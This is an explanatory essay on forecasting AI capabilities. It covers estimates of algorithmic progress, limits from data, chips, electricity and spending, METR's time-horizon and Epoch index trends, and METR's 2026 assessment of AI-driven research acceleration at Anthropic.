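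This is a good reply for abilities that have existed for a year or two, but it works less well for the newest ones if developers reach them by again spending more on thinking time. A forecast of what AI can do at any price may therefore be right well before AI can do the same work cheaply enough to replace people.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less training compute. Researchers do not observe it directly, so they estimate how much of AI's improvement came from extra compute and attribute the rest to better methods.

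Ho and colleagues put 179 models on a single scale of capability, an early version of the Epoch index, and assumed that

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta had trained each generation with a single set of methods. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year.

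That figure is very uncertain, mainly because of k. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold annual gain, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues' full range for the annual gain runs from a factor of 1, meaning no progress, to a factor of 50.

The estimate also includes anything that raises capability without raising training compute, such as better data or longer thinking. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1 was 0.51 units above GPT-4o. With k at 0.168, that is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 21, but part of the gain came from extra thinking, which takes more compute every time the model is used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a lower estimate, that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about ten.

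Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which models are compared. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. An earlier study of pretraining from 2012 to 2023 found a factor of only about three a year. A LessWrong commenter objected that the high estimate depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Such models are easy to match with less compute, so the high estimate is weak evidence of how fast the best methods are improving.

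Even so, most estimates attribute at least half of recent progress to algorithms. In Ho and colleagues' data, leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and would have gained about 0.3 with no increase in compute. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of progress.

Kaplan goes further, writing in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan adds that outside estimates of the Claude models' training compute have usually been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than five times GPT-4's compute, though they are much stronger than GPT-4. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, then after three years a training run of 10²⁶ operations would match one of about 2 × 10²⁸ operations using the older methods.

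Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made similar remarks on the same day. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports him saying that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. These statements are better evidence about Anthropic than outside estimates, but they may not apply to other laboratories. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, and the company has not published the compute used for each model.

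### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Ho and colleagues assumed that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. They acknowledged that this assumption might be false, and Gundlach and colleagues found evidence against it.

Gundlach's team tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models and removed recent improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Even after adding estimates from other research, the team could explain a gain of less than a hundredfold at small scale.

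Most of the missing gain appeared when they compared designs at several sizes. Before 2017, the standard language model was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer, which replaced it, can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. Its advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the experiments, and to an estimated 77-fold at the budgets of 2017. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the total gain since 2012:

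| Training compute (operations) | Total gain from better algorithms, 2012–2023 | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | about 20 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.3 × 10²² (a typical 2023 budget) | about 3,360 times | 2.1 times |

At the larger scale, 88% of the gain, measured logarithmically, came from the transformer and the Chinchilla team's correction to the split between model size and data. At the smaller scale, algorithms improved less than hardware, which gets about 32 times better in ten years under Moore's law.

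Measured progress therefore depends on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose a developer discovers nothing new but spends more each year to train larger transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. The models would seem to become 63% more efficient every year compared with an LSTM, but would remain twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

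There is good evidence that some methods gain from scale, but the figure of 3,360 is much less certain. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated the trends by several orders of magnitude. The 2020 scaling law for model size failed when extrapolated in the same way. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned transformers. The study also stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became important.

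If new methods need more compute to be useful, automating AI research might achieve less than people expect. AI systems could invent better algorithms quickly, but nobody could build chips as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they need more training compute than is available. It also offers a more hopeful explanation of the finding. Researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and they might look for other methods if compute were fixed.

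Forecasts of runaway progress often depend on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is high enough, each improvement speeds up the next by more than diminishing returns slow it down. Growing compute inflates r because it makes new algorithms look better than they would with fixed compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but thinks its effect is small.

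Davidson argues that the inflation is modest if companies compare each model with a recent one. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would need 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the apparent gain is about 3.3-fold. If the company instead tests the new methods at the 2025 budget, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the result, so the gain is 2.5-fold. Comparing the new methods with much older ones, from when budgets were a thousand times smaller, would inflate the gain far more.

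In Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the total gain from eleven years of improvements rises from 20 to 3,360 as compute grows by a factor of 1.3 million. Tripling the compute therefore raises the total gain about 1.5-fold, but would raise the gain from a typical single year's improvements by only a few percent. As a rough check, this supports Davidson, except for a year that produced something as important as the transformer. Such a method might also be hard to recognise without large experiments, since its advantage could be small, or even negative, in small ones.

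### Forecasting from compute alone

A 2023 forecast of AI ability based only on the size of training runs would have underestimated the Claude models of 2026. Adding a separate trend for algorithms corrects this, but algorithmic progress itself depends on compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the amount available for research. In that model, ten times the research labour with no extra compute makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast.

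In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, which rules out runaway progress from software alone. They conclude that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute.

The difference matters most if spending slows. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, the combined gain is about 25-fold. If compute growth slows to twofold a year and algorithms keep their pace, the combined gain is still about 12-fold. If the growth rate of algorithmic progress halves along with that of compute, the combined gain is only about 5-fold.

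## Data, chips, power and money as limits

Laboratories only partly control how fast compute can grow. A larger training run needs more text, chips, electricity and money, and the supply of each grows at a different rate.

### How much text there is

At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the best amount of training text for a compute budget C is √(20C/6) tokens, so quadrupling compute doubles the text needed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while web text grows by only 3%.

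In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later updated with figures for 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast when the text would run out, using Google's index as a measure of the public web. They estimated that the index covers about 250 billion pages, with 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they got 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Because much of this text is junk, they assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of it. They also assumed that repeated training could make the usable part count for up to five times its size, which left an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

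The largest datasets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would grow to 400 trillion in just over four years. The median forecast was therefore that text would run out in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Developers often train small models on more text than the Chinchilla-optimal amount, because small models are cheaper to run, and this could bring the date forward by about a year.

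The forecast has held up fairly well so far. The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. If xAI used all of them for pretraining at the Chinchilla ratio, it trained the model on about 41 trillion tokens, a tenth of the effective stock. Datasets that doubled every year from there would reach 400 trillion tokens around the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, suggested that public text might run out before 2027. That now looks too early for Anthropic at least, since a run of 10²⁶ operations at the Chinchilla ratio needs only about 18 trillion tokens. But laboratories rarely publish how much text they train their models on.

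Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens of text that search engines can't reach, and messaging apps about as many again. Demand for training data grows so fast that using all of this text would delay running out by only a year and a half, and it would gravely violate users' privacy. Paying people to write isn't practical either. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

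Images and video are a more realistic source of training data. Villalobos and colleagues thought there was too little of either to prevent a shortage, but Epoch AI suggested in 2025 that they might increase the stock of training data tenfold or more. That much extra data would help only if training on video improves valuable abilities about as much as training on text does.

### Training on the same text again

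In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much models gain from repeated passes over the same data. They found that repeating data or adding computer code could make up for losing as much as 75% of the text. Each further pass helped less, and they estimated that repetition could at most make a dataset as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size.

Their formula implies that every extra pass lowers the loss at least slightly. Kim and colleagues found otherwise when they trained models with 300 million parameters on just 200 million tokens, many times over. Loss fell at first and then rose, because the models had begun to memorise the training text, a problem called overfitting. Larger models also overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. (Muennighoff and colleagues knew about this and had left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit.)

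Two established remedies helped a lot. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and loss then fell steadily towards a floor of 3.43 as models grew. Kim and colleagues also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which helps because each model tends to pick up different patterns. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each achieved a lower loss than a single model of any size could reach.

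They estimate that, even with unlimited compute, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two remedies combined. A single small model trained to imitate eight kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so users wouldn't have to pay to run several models at once.

If demand for text doubles every year, a fivefold saving postpones the shortage by a little over two years. But 200 million tokens is about a 200,000th of what Grok 4 may have been trained on, so applying the result to current models requires extrapolating very far. The older results on repetition have a similar weakness, since a commenter on the LessWrong post *Slowdown after 2028* notes that they came from tests on fewer than a trillion tokens. Datasets of 40 trillion tokens may already be repetitive in effect, since they might include twenty explanations of the same equation.

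### Data written by models

Developers can also train models on text generated by other models. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Identifying which of this text is useful for training is harder than generating it.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often sort correct solutions from wrong ones. A model writes many problems and solutions, a program keeps those that pass its checks, and developers train the next model on them. Models can learn a lot from a small amount of human material. Epoch AI reports an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason from tens of millions of tokens of human-made, checkable problems, and generated trillions of tokens while practising on them. Games can also be scored automatically, and DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself.

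The evidence is more mixed where no program can check the answer. Models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models can produce more uniform and less realistic output, though Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing in human text reduced the problem. A second model can check the answers, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a dispute over how much a lack of data will matter if AI begins to automate its own development. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI to discover a way to learn any field from little human data. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, replies that AI research depends on skills nobody has written down, such as running an enormous computing cluster or choosing which experiment to try. Reed thinks that even if every employee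 of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would first need months of recordings, and their first attempt to use them would fail.

Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for several leading laboratories, says a shortage of human experts already limits this work and that rushing it would "just produce slop".

A shortage of text is more likely to change how developers use compute than to stop them using it. They can make up for scarce text with extra computation by making repeated passes over the same text, averaging models and checking solutions, which makes the supply of chips more important.

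### Chips and electricity

Analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth in new supply has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

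The size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The largest had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. Meta plans to have 3.7 million at its Hyperion site at the start of 2028.

If a little over 800,000 H100s can complete a training run a hundred times as large as GPT-4's in about three months, Hyperion's 3.7 million could complete about 9 × 10²⁷ operations in that time. A run of 10²⁹ operations would need about 11 times as many chips. At the recent pace, building up to that number would take two more years, until early 2030.

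Epoch AI's forecasts use different methods but reach similar figures. Sevilla et al. (2024), in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, considered power, chip manufacturing, data and delays inside very large clusters, and concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. *AI in 2030* extends the trend in training compute to 10²⁹ operations by the same year. At the Chinchilla ratio, a run of 10²⁹ operations would need about 580 trillion tokens, more than the effective stock of public text.

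Electricity looks like a looser limit. In the 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated that a single site drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts would support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations. A network of sites across the United States might draw up to 45 gigawatts, which would support a run of 2 × 10³⁰ operations if the connections between sites were fast enough. An Amazon site that serves Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, already has about 1.1 gigawatts, and Google DeepMind has trained models across several sites.

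Construction time could be a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that compute growth must slow because larger projects take longer. A site that needs more than a gigawatt typically takes several years to build, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. One example was Meta's Hyperion site, which was then expected to be finished in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now lists 3.7 million H100-equivalents there by January 2028. If that schedule holds, the delays will have been shorter than the argument assumed.

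### From 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ operations

If compute grows fourfold a year, a thousandfold increase takes log 1,000/log 4 years, or almost exactly five. The cost depends on how quickly operations get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical improvement in chips' cost-effectiveness at about 30% a year. A later Epoch AI estimate, reported by Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, is 49% a year since 2023. Suppose that the run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million in chip time:

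| Growth in compute per year | Years to reach 10²⁹ | Cost of the final run if each dollar buys 30% more compute every year | Cost if it buys 49% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 4.3 | $32 billion | $18 billion |
| 4 times | 5.0 | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| 3 times | 6.3 | $19 billion | $8 billion |
| 2 times | 10.0 | $7 billion | $2 billion |

If training compute grows fourfold a year and compute per dollar improves by 30% a year, the cost of the largest run triples every year. Slower growth makes the final run cheaper because prices have longer to fall.

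Someone must also buy the chips before the run can start. If a run takes three months and chips last four years, the run uses a sixteenth of their working life. The cluster for the five-year case would then cost 16 times as much as the run, or about $220 billion to $430 billion. *AI in 2030* gives a figure of about $200 billion. By comparison, the New Carlisle site cost $35 billion.

The hourly price of renting a chip can also rise. It went up by about 30% in early 2026, as demand for AI agents exceeded the supply of chips.

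### When spending can no longer multiply

Companies have paid for this growth so far. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

In May 2026, Josh You argued in the Epoch AI newsletter that this growth must soon slow unless AI transforms the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its computing capacity. Together they probably had 15% to 20% of the world's total at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's capacity triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, they can't grow much faster than the industry.

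The industry would then have to more than double its spending every year to maintain fourfold growth. It already spends almost $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, or nearly 1% of world output. Even doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of current world output. You thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. The largest builders may already need funding beyond their own earnings. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow that summer.

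You does not expect progress to stop, because even with constant spending, companies would keep adding chips, and the chips would keep improving. But the compute that a year's spending buys would grow by only 30% to 49% annually. A tenfold increase would then take six to nine years, compared with 20 months at fourfold annual growth.

Better methods might make up for this. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. Cheaper chips can explain only a small part of that fall. However, this rate measures how quickly existing abilities become cheaper, and new abilities may not appear at the same pace. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that progress could keep accelerating without much larger training runs, as AI takes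 on more of the research into algorithms.

This reply is weaker if better methods themselves require more compute. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year regardless, constant spending would still allow a combined gain of eight- or ninefold a year. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute, progress would instead slow to about a quarter of its current speed.

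The Claude models of 2026 seem to support the more optimistic view, because most of them took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. But Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at the time, and Transformer reports that most of the compute used for AI research and development goes to experiments and producing data rather than to final training runs. Anthropic's record is therefore good evidence that training runs don't have to grow much, but it can't show how fast methods would improve if total compute stopped growing.

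## Extending capability trends into the future

Most forecasters plot measured ability against release date and extend the line. Few work forward from supplies of text, chips and money. Extending the line doesn't require knowing how much of the past improvement came from compute and how much from better methods, as long as the two together keep producing gains. Forecasters most often extend the trends in METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

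### How METR builds the time horizon

In 2025 METR wanted to put GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as models that write complex programs. No single benchmark covered that range of difficulty, so METR combined three, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The easiest had 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer one to 30 seconds. The hardest had problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR timed skilled people on the tasks and used their times to measure difficulty. It then gave about 170 tasks to 13 models, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025).

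For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from one towards zero as tasks get longer:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, β sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is 50%. The chance is 80% at a length of h × 4^(−1/β), so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview had horizons of about 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%, which fits a β of 1.

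Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR has no data for 95% or 99%. By the formula, with a β of 1, the 95% horizon is 1/19 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of it. For Mythos Preview, those would be about 50 minutes and 10 minutes, but nobody has checked whether the curve holds at such high success rates.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of the horizon against release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

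The seven-month doubling trend was too slow. In early 2026 METR added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones, and the LessWrong post *METR time horizons* put the new pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with roughly threefold a year before 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues also reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Doubling every seven months from 59 minutes would have given only about 7 hours by then. The two figures come from different tasks, but the old trend still looks about fourfold too low after 20 months.

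### How the Epoch index joins many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index rests on the assumption that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, test B links A to C. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

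Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 130 would score 12%, one at 140 would score 50%, and one at 150 would score 88%. Models at 170 and 180 would both score above 99%, so only harder benchmarks could separate them. The newest models' position therefore depends on a few of the hardest tests.

Naam's rule of thumb in *The Real World vs the Graphs* is that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 15 points between June 2025 and June 2026, which would be three doublings, or one every four months. This agrees well with METR's figure, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks because both measures rely heavily on programming and other work that a computer can mark.

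Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that nobody has shown that five index points on the vertical axis represent the same amount of improvement at 130 as at 170, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. Stretching the top of the scale would keep every model in the same order but could turn a straight line into an accelerating one. Hours are real units, but going from 100 hours to 200 need not be as hard as going from one to two. The objection does little to weaken the claim that models are improving, but it is a serious problem for claims about how much faster they are improving than before.

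### From 27 hours to a working year

A full-time year of work is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times a 27-hour horizon, so reaching it takes about 6.2 doublings (log₂ 74). At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would reach a 2,000-hour horizon in about 22 months, in autumn 2028. At the old seven-month pace, it would take about 43 months, until mid-2030. A horizon of one working month needs only 2.6 doublings, which would take nine months at the current pace and 18 at the old one. At either pace, models would reach the one-month horizon before the earliest date METR projected for it in 2025.

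A 2,000-hour horizon would mean that a model completes half of the self-contained, mostly software tasks that take a skilled person a year, but not that it could hold down a job for a year. According to Second Thoughts, people read the 2025 study as confirming that AI would replace most remote workers within five years, though the study hardly addressed that question.

It may also be impossible to measure such a horizon. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Doing the same with 2,000-hour tasks would take 200,000 hours, or a hundred years of one person's work, and the models would be long out of date by the time the results were in.

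### Error bars and tidy tasks

METR already has trouble measuring much shorter horizons. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model completes nearly all of them, METR has too few failures to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace.

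Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how such an estimate can upset a forecast. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40. The best model then stood at about five hours. Within weeks METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, and in March, Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. But METR's figure in November was 27 hours. Unless the change of tasks distorts the comparison, the January forecast was about right, and the March correction put too much weight on one noisy measurement. (Cotra had warned against taking the 12 hours literally.)

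More data would narrow the error bars, but it wouldn't make the tasks more realistic. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. The tasks are easy to check, never require a model to coordinate or compete with anyone else, seldom require it to economise on a scarce resource, and rarely penalise mistakes. Witkin also considers METR's group of human testers too small and drawn too heavily from its network, which matters because METR measures the length of a task by how long they take to complete it.

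METR's November update included some less tidy tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are getting better at this kind of work. METR rated recent ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. But two verbal grades aren't enough to extrapolate from, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

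Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar divide. The speed-up that the index showed when reasoning models arrived also appeared in the time horizon and in a collection of maths benchmarks. A fourth measure, built from a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI had only a year of earlier data for that measure, so it could have missed a change. Still, developers had concentrated their reinforcement learning on the kinds of task where progress sped up.

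### Minutes instead of hours

Ramez Naam's essay compares the trend lines with records of work inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google have both published how often their agents complete real research tasks of different lengths. Naam estimates that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes, and OpenAI's on tasks of 16 minutes. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Estimates based on the index and the rule of five points per doubling were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

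If a 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would delay the forecast by log₂ 33, or about five doublings. That is 18 months at the current pace and 35 months at the old one. The table shows how long a model would take to reach 2,000 hours from each starting point:

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
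| 8.8 hours (index-based estimate for OpenAI, 80% success) | 7.8 | 28 months | 55 months |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's real work, 80% success) | 12.9 | 46 months | 90 months |

METR's researchers had expected some gap. They measure a task's length by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and they knew that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's researchers are specialists, so if the full tenfold difference applies, only about a 3.3-fold gap is left to explain, which is six months of progress at the current pace. Naam acknowledges this, and also that exponential growth closes even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings.

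More damagingly, Naam claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on the trend lines. If growth stayed that slow, the delay would keep getting longer. At half of METR's pace, the 12.9 doublings from 16 minutes would take almost eight years.

Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allow a rough check. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the middle of each range puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. Extrapolating the same curves to tasks much shorter than those they were fitted to puts the 80%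 horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October.

So Naam appears to be right about the 80% success level. At the 50% level, the gap is smaller, about twelvefold, and grows slowly. Agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. This calculation uses only four percentages, and the mix of tasks may have changed. If researchers give agents harder tasks as they improve, the figures understate the progress.

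Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. These records are probably more useful than METR's chart for forecasting when AI could do research unaided. The chart is still better for comparing models over several years, since the companies' records cover only months.

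### METR's review of Anthropic

Agents that do even part of a researcher's work could change the slope of every trend line discussed so far, because those researchers build the next models. METR tried to measure this effect at Anthropic. Its staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

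METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

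Most of the METR staff on the project gave an overall estimate of a 2x speed-up on well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3x or 3x would not surprise them. thezvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, so the low end of the METR staff's range was the top of his.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI accounted for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

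Naam summarises a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI. Their explanation is compatible with what METR ruled out, since a company can spend more on experiments, staff and data while its training runs grow no faster than before. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with the leading developers, which fits the lower estimate of 1.4. The 80% is therefore the weakest of METR's main numbers. It is a guess about causes, and the public can't see most of the evidence for it.

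Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys in May, partly because earlier research had shown that people judge such effects poorly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

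Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower in early 2025. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so those who remained were probably the ones AI helps least.

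A 12-fold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling for the company. If agents make half of the work 12 times as fast but leave the other half unchanged, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the total time falls to 54% of what it was. The pace then rises 1.85-fold, and it could only double even if the agents were infinitely fast.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that readers must rely on its judgment more than is ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. This reason is plausible, but also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares.

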